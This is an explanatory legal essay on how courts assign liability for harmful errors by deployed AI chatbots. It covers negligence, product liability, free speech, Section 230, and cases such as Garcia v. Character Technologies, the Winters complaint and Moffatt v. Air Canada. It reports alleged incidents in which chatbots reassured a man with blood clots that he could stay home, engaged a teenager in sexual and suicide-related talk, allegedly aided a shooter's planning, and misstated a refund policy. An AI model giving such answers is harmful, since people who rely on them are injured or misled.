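# What error standard deployed AI systems should be held to compared with humans

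## AI errors, human errors and the three main liability rules

In private law, liability rules for AI errors determine who pays when an AI system's wrong answer harms someone. People now ask these systems about their symptoms, savings and legal problems, and businesses use them to answer customers. In July 2026, lawyers for Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleged in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) that answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT had kept him resting at home in a recliner instead of seeing a doctor, until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

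ChatGPT is not a doctor, but a court still needs a standard for judging its answers. The court could compare them with what a doctor, a sensible friend or a better chatbot would have said. It could also drop the comparison and make OpenAI pay for every wrong answer that injures someone, although courts don't make doctors pay for all of their mistakes. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) starts from the observation that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so harm is bound to happen. The remaining questions are when the developer (the company that builds and trains the system) or the deployer (the business or professional that uses it with customers, clients or patients) should pay for that harm, and whether human performance is the right standard for deciding.

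### Factual errors and advisory errors

A factual error is a false statement about the world, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist or a description of a refund rule the company never had. People can often find these errors by looking something up. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

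An advisory error is a recommendation that a competent adviser would not have given on the same information. Advice can turn out terribly without being an advisory error, because the caller left something out or had a rare disease that looked like a common one, and bad advice can turn out fine. So the embolism doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT's advice to Winters was an advisory error. To show that, somebody has to work out what a competent adviser would have told him after reading what he typed. The definition therefore compares the AI with a human before any court has picked a liability rule.

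One answer can contain both a statement of fact ("This is not dangerous") and advice ("stay at home tonight"). If the symptoms were dangerous but nobody could have known that from the caller's description, the statement was false but the advice was still competent.

Either kind becomes a harmful error once someone relies on it and is harmed as a result. A made-up case that a lawyer spots before filing is only a factual error.

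### One wrong answer and an error rate

The error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of times the system or person did the task. A hospital choosing between two systems will want to know their error rates. A court is usually considering a single error, and the judge can't tell from the rate whether anyone was careless in that case.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) explains why with the example of a spill on a grocery store floor. The law requires the store to take reasonable care in the circumstances, but doesn't set a fixed time limit, such as three minutes, for cleaning up the spill. Deciding whether the store took reasonable care is "not simply a matter of counting". Statistics about other stores may help, but a store with cleaner floors than the others can still be careless if an employee sees a puddle and walks past it.

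A further complication is that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that institutions have designed their safeguards for human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get sloppy at repetitive work, and hospital staff write on a patient's limb so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Human errors also cluster. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong tends to get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Language models, they write, make errors at seemingly random times and with undiminished confidence, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. Current models are much better than the January 2025 models they described, but a lower error rate doesn't make the remaining errors resemble human ones.

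Suppose nurses give harmful advice to 5 callers in 1,000 and a chatbot does so to 2. The chatbot is safer, but one of its 2 errors may be recommending cough syrup to a woman who typed that she was coughing up blood and couldn't breathe, a mistake no nurse would have made. The error rate measures how many people were harmed, but not who they were or how obvious the mistake was.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, concluded from the same gap that AI tools may well reduce the total number of injuries, but that the people they do injure may no longer be able to recover damages, because the errors have become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" and are no longer any user's fault. Selbst was writing about tools that make recommendations to doctors and financial advisers. The worry seems at least as strong for a chatbot that talks directly to the patient, because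 there is no professional in between whose care a court could examine.

### What an injured person has to prove

Tort law is the civil law under which people sue over harm caused by others, usually without a contract between them. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists its purposes as compensating the injured, deterring excessive risks and righting wrongs. These purposes can conflict, which is part of why people disagree about AI errors. For example, a rule that compensates everyone may deter the release of a system that would have reduced injuries overall.

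Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out the elements of the ordinary claim, each of which the claimant must show to be more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant some care. American courts now read this broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants seldom contest it.
- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of care that the law requires in that activity.
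- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and it was not too remote or unforeseeable a result. With advice, the first part turns on what the claimant would otherwise have done. A man who would have stayed at home whatever the chatbot told him loses here.
- **Damage.** There was an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence.

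Bodily injury is the standard kind of damage. Courts often reject claims for purely financial losses, with exceptions such as professional malpractice, so it can be harder to sue over an error about a pension than over an equally bad error about chest pain.

The three main liability rules differ mostly over breach. Causation and damage stay in all of them.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by falling below the standard of care, which is usually what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's position. Choi stresses that this means how people should behave. That can be stricter than how they usually behave, because a whole industry can be careless at once. For doctors and lawyers, courts apply a version called the professional standard, which requires them to match the practice of competent members of their profession.

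Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The textbook example is the soda bottle that leaves the factory flawed and explodes in a customer's hand: the manufacturer pays, however good its inspections were. The attraction for AI is that the claimant need not find out what went on inside the system or the company. The company, which presumably knows most about preventing errors, has to use that knowledge or bear the cost. Choi doubts the presumption. If developers don't know how to prevent the errors at a sensible price, strict liability works only as a penalty on releasing the system. (People who think the system should never have gone out will not see that as an objection.)

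A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes every unit unsafe in the same way, unlike the defect in the exploding bottle, which departed from its design. American courts use two tests. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a safer feasible design would have reduced risk by more than it cost. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary users are entitled to expect. Design defect is part of product liability, which began as a strict regime, but Choi notes that most of that law now relies on ideas of reasonableness close to negligence. The risk-utility test still compares a product with another possible product, so it needs no comparison with a human adviser.

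A claimant can rely on more than one rule. Winters's lawyers plead design defect, strict liability for failure to warn, and negligence, all over the same advice. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think this variety of rules is right in principle. They see the critical question as whether tort law can handle such different approaches to what looks from a distance like a single subject.

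### The system itself never pays

An AI system is not a legal person and can't own money or be a party to a lawsuit, so every claim has to be brought against a company or a human being. Air Canada once argued that its website chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and lost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), recounts the episode and reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with this kind of defence. California still barred it in section 1714.46 (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

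English lawyers expect the same result without a statute. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs. According to *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the statement, anyone harmed by a chatbot's false statement must bring the claim against a legal person, such as a developer, deployer or user.

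Who is liable depends on the setting. When a lawyer files a brief with invented citations, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) holds the lawyer who signed it responsible, whatever tool produced the draft. A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without AI. The taskforce thought the developer of a general-purpose model was less likely to owe a duty when customers used the model in a way the developer could not foresee. A&O Shearman remarks that this leaves the businesses between that developer and the public in a "squeezed middle".

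Negligence is a judgment about how people designed, tested or used a system, so "the AI was negligent" can only be shorthand. A careful company can release a system that one day produces an appalling answer, and a careless one can avoid such answers for years by luck. Arguments about the right "standard for AI" often switch between comparing a chatbot's answer with a nurse's and comparing a developer's conduct with a reasonable developer's.

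### Compared with whom

The comparator is the person, group or system against which someone judges an AI system's performance. There are at least five candidates.

1. **The average person.** Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes the law's reasonable person as a guide for AI behaviour, on the ground that human behaviour has set the norm in the fields AI is entering. (The reasonable person is not quite the average one, who is careless now and then.) On medical questions this is a low bar, since most people know little medicine.
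2. **The competent professional.** This is far more demanding, and it requires a decision that a chatbot open to everybody is doing a professional's job. "ChatGPT is not a doctor" is an objection to this comparator.
3. **The professional using AI.** One might expect this pair to do at least as well as the professional alone. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI suggestion was wrong. The pair has its own error rate, and nobody can work it out from the other two. The comparator may also become harder to avoid, since the UK taskforce thinks a professional could in some circumstances be negligent for not using AI.
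4. **The best available system.** This bar rises with every release, and a system could beat every human adviser and still fail it. Ordinary negligence law doesn't go so far: Choi would not expect a reasonable AI developer to have adopted cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.
5. **No adviser at all.** Some people who ask a chatbot about a pain in the chest would otherwise have asked nobody. Against that alternative even a mediocre system may prevent harm, which makes this the most forgiving comparator and the one developers have most reason to like.

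Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a mixed standard that would compare a system's injury rate with the combined rate of all the people and AI systems that do the task. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes this as keeping negligence's fault-based structure while changing the group used for comparison.

### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout. Each year, 1,000,000 people ask about symptoms that might be urgent. Most call a nurse phone line, and the rest use one of two AI systems.

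| Who answers | People per year | Harmful errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse phone lines | 800,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| System A | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| System B | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

A harmful error here occurs when a person is told that their symptoms can wait when they can't, and the person waits. Each one costs $20,000. Every such answer is false, so it is at least a factual error. It is also an advisory error only if a competent nurse with the same information would have answered differently.

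A competent nurse would have avoided 250 of System A's 300 errors. Of the nurses' 4,000 errors, 1,000 fell below competent practice. In the other 3,000, the nurse did what a competent nurse would do and the caller was still harmed. A fix for System A would cost $1 million a year and prevent 100 of its errors.

If the three groups of callers have similar complaints, nurses answering System A's 100,000 people would make about 500 harmful errors, compared with System A's 300. But a competent nurse would have avoided 250 of System A's errors and only about 125 of the nurses'.

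## Whether an AI answer is a product, a service or a statement

Before a court can decide whether someone must pay for an AI system's wrong answer, it has to decide whether the answer is a product, a service or a statement. Product liability applies only to products. For a service, the injured person normally has to prove negligence. For a statement, whether anyone has to pay depends on who made it and to whom, and sometimes nobody does.

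| If the answer is | Main rules | What a caller harmed by System A would argue |
|---|---|---|
| A product | Design defect, failure to warn, strict liability | The system was unsafe as designed, perhaps because the developer left out the $1 million fix |
| A service | Negligence, perhaps the professional standard | The company running the system took too little care, or a competent nurse would have spotted the danger |
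| A statement | Negligent misstatement, or no liability if the company counts as a mere publisher | The company owed this caller some care over what its system told them |

If a court treated the developer of System A, from the invented example, like the publisher of a reference book, all 300 callers harmed each year might get nothing from the developer. Product status would improve their chances of compensation and might also let them seek punitive damages, which American courts have awarded against makers who knew of a danger and gave no warning (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

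### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical charts

American courts first faced this question with printed books. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam. The court held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product, though its paper and print may be.

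The court mainly feared that strict liability for words would deter people from sharing what they know. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule that would cover only books that teach dangerous physical activities, but the court said it could not draw a workable line between books on how to exercise properly and books on how to live a good life.

The negligence claim also failed. The court held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books or to warn readers that it hasn't done so. Other courts had already rejected claims by a nursing student who tried a textbook's constipation remedy and by the family of a dieter who died. In a New York case, a student hurt while doing a science project from a textbook lost because the court considered reading to be the book's intended use, and reading hadn't caused the injury.

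The plaintiffs' best argument came from cases about aeronautical charts. Jeppesen sold charts that pilots use to land by instruments, and several courts in the 1980s had held that these charts were products. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart left out the highest land near the landing site. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the written figures were right, but the chart showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales, which made it easy to misread. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen was liable even though the mistake came from a government landing procedure that it had turned into a chart. That ruling weakens an AI developer's argument that its system only repeats what was in its sources.

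The Ninth Circuit distinguished the charts from the mushroom guide by calling the charts "highly technical tools", most like a compass. A compass can injure its owner by exploding, or by malfunctioning and leading them over a cliff. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might belong in the same group. It compared the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass.

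Courts treat tools as products and ideas as something else. The line is less clear than it appears in the opinion, because a mushroom guide and a landing chart both describe nature for people doing something dangerous. One plausible difference is how much judgment is left to the user. A pilot in cloud reads an altitude off the chart and flies it, while a forager has to decide whether a description matches the mushroom in the basket.

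### A chatbot that answers one person

A chatbot can give answers on both sides of the line in the same conversation. If a forager asks how to recognise a death cap, the reply could have come from the encyclopedia, and under the 1991 ruling it would be an idea. If the forager then uploads a photograph, asks whether this particular mushroom is safe, and is told that it is edible, the chatbot has done the matching that a reader of the book does alone, and its answer looks much more like a reading from an instrument.

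System A's answers are of the photograph type. A caller types in symptoms and gets back an instruction to wait or to seek help. The ruling's other reasons also fit badly here. Putnam hadn't written its book, whereas the developer built the system that wrote the answer and could have tested it on thousands of questions before release. Strict liability also couldn't scare a human author away from the subject, because there isn't one. But it might lead the developer to make the system refuse medical questions, and people who would otherwise have asked nobody would then lose whatever good advice it gave. The judges' concern about lost information therefore still applies, although a company's product manager would be withholding it rather than an author.

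Tailoring an answer to the user doesn't make it a product, though. A nurse on the phone also tailors advice to the caller, and few people would call that advice a product. Tailoring makes an answer less like a book, but the answer could still be more like a compass, which is a product, or more like the nurse's advice, which is a service.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the mother's claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so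 the judge decided only whether they could support a claim.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product liability doesn't cover ideas. The judge agreed that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products. But she followed a Florida case in which someone struck by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The court in that case held that the app was a product. She concluded that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

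The alleged design defects were the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to shut out indecent content. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, but the judge reasoned that these harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

A later court could apply that link very broadly, since almost any bad answer is possible only because of how somebody designed the system. If that is enough for product liability, the exception for ideas covers almost nothing. If a court instead requires claimants to point to specific features, such as missing age checks, a plain wrong answer about chest pain may stay outside product liability.

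Lawyers disagree about what the case decided. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls it a complete game-changer, and Morrison Foerster gives its reading in the title *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling. The judge's wording is firmer than Mondaq's description, but only for the design claims. No appeal court has reviewed the ruling. In July 2025 the judge refused permission for an early appeal, and Rinkerman dates the announcement of a settlement to 7 January 2026.

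The negligence part of the ruling got less attention but may matter as much for wrong answers. Putnam owed its readers no duty to check the book, but Judge Conway held that Character Technologies did owe a duty on the facts alleged, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. A claimant who fails to show that the app is a product could still rely on that duty.

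### The 2026 lawsuits

The same dispute now arises in larger cases, most of them against OpenAI. Stan (2026) counted more than 20 pending suits in June, when Florida became the first state to sue the company (*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue that ChatGPT is a defective product under the consumer-expectations test. In its filings in the consolidated California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review thinks this description will be decisive if a court accepts it.

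Three more suits concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which the gunman allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss them. It argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Rinkerman notes that the complaint by Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the attack, relies on OpenAI's own descriptions of ChatGPT as a product. The product hazards it lists include false or fabricated outputs that appear authoritative, which is close to pleading a factual error as a defect.

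The 2026 rulings have mostly settled questions other than this one. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal judge in California let a suit over a man's suicide continue alongside a state case about his killing of his mother. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) explains that the judge doubted the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. The ruling was about which court hears which claims and did not change ChatGPT's legal status.

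The pastor's suit, which Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* also covers, may be a better test than any of these, because Winters doesn't claim that a chatbot seduced him or helped a criminal. If he wins on design defect, it will be hard to keep ordinary errors in advice out of product liability.

### Free speech and Section 230

American developers have two defences that could defeat a claim even if the answer is a product. One is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive its chatbots' output. Judge Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they were. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which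 Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a platform hands its decisions to a language model.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, thinks the judge was badly wrong. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without protection the government could control what information AI systems give people, and private litigants could force developers to remove ideas they dislike. The warning is persuasive for political opinions but less so for telling a man with blood clots to rest, although the same principle protected equally dangerous information in the mushroom guide.

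If AI output is speech, people could still bring some claims over it, just as they already sue over libel and misrepresentation. But courts would likely require proof of fault, as the Ninth Circuit preferred to do for ideas, and strict liability would likely become much harder to establish.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is the other defence. It protects platforms from liability for information that somebody else provided, so a forum isn't liable as publisher when a member posts bad medical advice. A chatbot composes its own sentences, so most of its answers seem to fall outside this protection. A developer could argue that the content ultimately comes from other people's writing or from the user's prompt. That argument is stronger when the system accurately quotes an error from a web page than when it introduces the error while paraphrasing.

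The Florida court did not address Section 230, as Bloomberg Government notes, so the case can't support Stan's statement that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), is about advertising. A federal court in California let claims proceed on the theory that ads made with Meta's generative AI tools were partly Meta's own creation. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter think platforms may lose Section 230 protection for such ads if other courts agree. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision came before any findings of fact and binds no other court.

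Still, Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have become more reluctant to apply the Section 230 shield to generative AI at an early stage, and Quinn Emanuel finds that claims about a system's design survive more often than claims about publishing other people's content. Social media cases show the same pattern. Massachusetts's highest court unanimously refused Meta the shield in a case about Instagram features that allegedly hook children. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* attacks that ruling for severely limiting, or perhaps ending, the statute's effect in the state. In another case against Meta, a court held that the Supreme Court's protection of content moderation doesn't settle whether the First Amendment bars liability for design. Meta expects to win on appeal, according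 to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

This pushes claimants to describe a wrong answer as a bad design. That may be manageable for medical advice, where a lawyer can argue that the developer should have made the system send anyone with certain symptoms to a doctor. It's harder to identify the design feature that made a chatbot invent a refund rule.

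### The horseradish case and the new EU directive

On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* carried a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, but reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ* explains that the correct time was two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction and sued under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which doesn't require proof of fault.

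The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the reader in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), holding that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice is not a defective product. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by English barristers, explains that health advice is a service, and the product liability directive did not cover services. The advice also could not make the newspaper itself defective, because a defect must be inherent in the product, and the advice had no connection with the paper and ink that carried it. The reader could still rely on other liability rules, such as national rules based on fault. *Product Liability for Information products?* considers the result correct but does not accept every argument for it.

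Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It lists software as a product. Under its recitals (the explanatory part at the front, which guides judges but isn't binding on its own), software includes AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. The argument that ChatGPT is only a service is therefore much weaker in Europe than in California. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of media files and e-books, so it is unclear whether the text an AI system writes counts as part of the product or as information.

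The best argument for treating a wrong AI answer as a product defect starts from the horseradish ruling. The newspaper could have printed the right number without any change to the physical paper, but an AI system's answers come from the software. A tendency to reassure people who have the symptoms of an embolism is therefore as much a characteristic of that software as a tendency to crash. The recitals also treat live traffic data in a navigation system as something a manufacturer can be liable for, and that is information too. Excluding AI answers would be odd, because the law would then cover software that sets the wrong dose on an insulin pump but not software that displays the same wrong dose for the patient to inject.

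Those who classify an AI answer as information can answer that the EU's legislators had AI in mind when they excluded information, and made no exception for AI-generated information. A reader who follows bad advice in a newspaper column has no product claim, even if an AI system drafted the column. On this view, the same words should not support a claim when they appear in a chat window, because in both cases the reader is harmed by believing a sentence and acting on it.

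There is also a case for calling the answer a service, and it is strongest for the deployer. Suppose a hospital sends some callers to nurses and others to System A. All of them wanted advice from the hospital, and it would be strange if their rights against it depended on whether a nurse or System A took the call. But the developer could still face a product claim. A surgeon provides a service using a scalpel, which is a product, and System A's developer could likewise be a manufacturer while the hospital is responsible for its care.

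The product reading seems stronger for a system that a company sells to do one job, like System A, because one can say what the software was supposed to produce and that it failed. The information reading is strongest for a general chatbot that gets a fact wrong. Winters's case falls between the two, since he was using a general chatbot for a specialist's job. A claimant who establishes that the system is a product must still show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The directive covers personal injury and some damage to property and data, so someone who only lost money on an invented refund rule can't use it under either reading.

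### England and the 1987 Act

England still uses the old definition. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 directive into UK law, defines a product as goods or electricity, and English judges have usually understood goods to be things one can touch. In *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that software delivered electronically was not goods, although it was applying different regulations. Standalone software therefore probably falls outside the Act, but this is uncertain, partly because the Court of Justice took the opposite view in the same dispute in 2021. Software inside a physical device is an easier case because the device is a product. If a manufacturer built System A into a bedside monitor, a patient could sue under the Act over a defect in the monitor. A patient who used the same system on a website probably could not, and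 the difference has no obvious purpose.

The Law Commission, which recommends law reform for England and Wales, included a review of product liability in its September 2025 work programme. Digital products and AI are among its main reasons for looking at the Act again. Until Parliament amends the Act's definition of a product, someone in England who is talked out of calling an ambulance by a chatbot will probably have to sue in negligence, or under a contract if they paid for the service.

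## Negligence and the care a company takes over what its system says

Negligence is about what people did, so a system's wrong answer is only the first piece of evidence in a negligence claim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took this approach to chatbots in its legal statement of July 2026. According to the London law firm Slaughter and May, the taskforce would have judges focus on the careless acts that let a false output through, such as decisions in design, testing and deployment, rather than on the output itself.

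*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) lists what a judge would often need to examine: which system the defendant tested and deployed, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to choose a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. When a system has learned its behaviour from data, attention shifts to what the developers trained it on and how they tested the results. The claim may not succeed if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

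Suppose two systems tell a man with blood clots in his lungs to rest at home. One developer had tested its system on thousands of descriptions of emergencies and happened to miss his combination of symptoms. Only the other developer looks careless, because it had never tested emergencies.

### The Learned Hand formula

That leaves the problem of how much care is enough. The best-known answer comes from an American judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had been away for 21 hours, and Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept somebody aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

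B < P × L

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, and in that case P is the reduction in the probability of harm. In the invented example, the fix for System A would prevent 100 harmful errors among 100,000 callers a year, so P is 0.001 per caller. Each error costs $20,000, so the fix would prevent an average of $20 of harm per caller. Since the fix costs only $10 per caller, a developer that leaves it out is negligent.

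System A is still safer than the nurses, but the formula uses neither error rate, because it compares System A with and without the fix.

Human performance can become relevant again under Mandagere's last point, whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Withdrawing a system is also a precaution, and its value depends on what the callers would do instead. If System A's callers all went to the nurses, they would suffer about 500 harmful errors instead of 300, so withdrawing System A would leave them worse off overall. If a system made 700 harmful errors, reasonable care might require withdrawing it.

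The result depends on the estimates. It would reverse if the average harm were below $10,000, which is what the fix costs for each error it prevents, or if the fix prevented fewer than 50 errors. B also includes the cost of side effects. If the fix made System A send thousands of healthy people to emergency rooms, those visits could easily cost more than the $1 million in the developer's budget.

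Courts seldom do these calculations. American juries are usually instructed on reasonable care, and English judges weigh much the same considerations without a formula. Courts also judge the risk as a reasonable company would have seen it beforehand. This protects a developer from being judged in hindsight, but a company that skipped an obvious test can't use its ignorance of the result as a defence.

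### Which callers the fix would have saved

Even if a court finds the developer careless, a caller must still prove that the fix would have prevented her own injury. System A harmed 300 people, and the fix would have protected 100 of them. If nobody can tell which 100, each injured caller has a one-in-three chance of being among them, which doesn't meet the "more likely than not" standard of proof. All 300 would lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing even though it should have spent $1 million on the fix.

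With software, unlike a nurse line, an expert can run the same question again to see whether a fix would have changed the answer. A&O Shearman notes that the UK taskforce suggests such experiments, including simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. The expert could put a caller's exact words through System A with the fix installed. If the answers vary from run to run, she could repeat the question a hundred times and count how often each answer appears.

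This works only if somebody kept the words and the relevant version of the system. Mandagere explains that where a developer should have recorded the inputs and didn't, an English court may view the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. In *Fairchild*, decided in 2002, the House of Lords considered workers who developed an asbestos cancer after several employers had carelessly exposed them. The workers couldn't show which exposure was responsible, and the court accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. English courts haven't applied *Fairchild* outside personal injury, so although it might help System A's callers, it is unlikely to help somebody who lost money on a false refund rule.

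### What industry custom proves

A developer accused of carelessness often replies that its competitors do the same. Hand dealt with that defense in an earlier case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver to pick up the weather forecast that had led other tugs to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the defendants had followed the custom of their trade. Hand still held them liable, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

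Industry custom is still useful evidence. If most developers of medical chatbots test them on descriptions of heart attacks, a developer that doesn't will struggle to argue that testing was impractical. Following the custom helps a defendant, but it is less conclusive evidence than a departure from it.

Technical standards work in much the same way in a negligence claim. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce regards expert evidence and industry guidance, such as the material in the AI Standards Hub, as a "useful yardstick". A certificate showing that a company followed a standard would probably carry more weight if the standard covered the error in dispute, since a company could have a documented testing process and still deploy a system that misses too many embolisms.

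### Liability for careless false statements

A caller who is physically injured can sue in ordinary negligence. Someone who relied on a false statement and lost only money usually has to sue for negligent misstatement, which has extra requirements. Judges added these requirements because a single careless statement can cost thousands of strangers money, even if the speaker never intended most of them to use it.

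The English version comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, a 1963 House of Lords decision. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference "without responsibility". The client then failed. The judges accepted that a careless statement could make the speaker liable for purely financial loss, but the disclaimer protected the bank.

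For a chatbot's answer, the claim has these steps:

1. **A statement by somebody.** A company or a person made the false statement, had it made on their behalf, or adopted it.
2. **Responsibility.** That company or person took on responsibility to the claimant for the statement's accuracy. A court can infer this from the relationship between them.
3. **Carelessness.** They failed to take reasonable care over whether the statement was true.
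4. **Reasonable reliance.** The claimant acted on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
5. **Loss.** The claimant ended up worse off as a result.

None of these steps requires the system itself to have known or intended anything. With chatbots, the first and fourth steps cause most of the difficulty.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The claimant established every step in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, that it did not accept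 applications after travel.

Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The correspondence went on until February 2023, when an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider dealing with a customer. The airline argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its website. Rivers said it had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. He therefore found that Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was reasonable. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

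The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should apparently have been C$670.88. The decision contains two C$10 mistakes in addition, both in Air Canada's favour.)

Rivers dealt with carelessness very briefly. He had no evidence about how the airline had tested the chatbot, since Air Canada provided no information about what kind of system it was. In effect he inferred carelessness from a wrong answer that the airline couldn't explain, which comes close to strict liability. That seems fair in this case, because Air Canada knew its own refund rule and could easily have checked what the chatbot told customers about it. The same inference would be much weaker for wrong advice about chest pain, because a company can test carefully for such errors and still miss some.

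Moffatt had no lawyer and an employee represented Air Canada, so nobody argued the law in much depth. Other courts also don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal. The decision is still interesting because Rivers compared the chatbot with an ordinary web page, and it didn't matter whether a human agent would have made the same mistake.

### The UK taskforce on duty, chatbots and careless users

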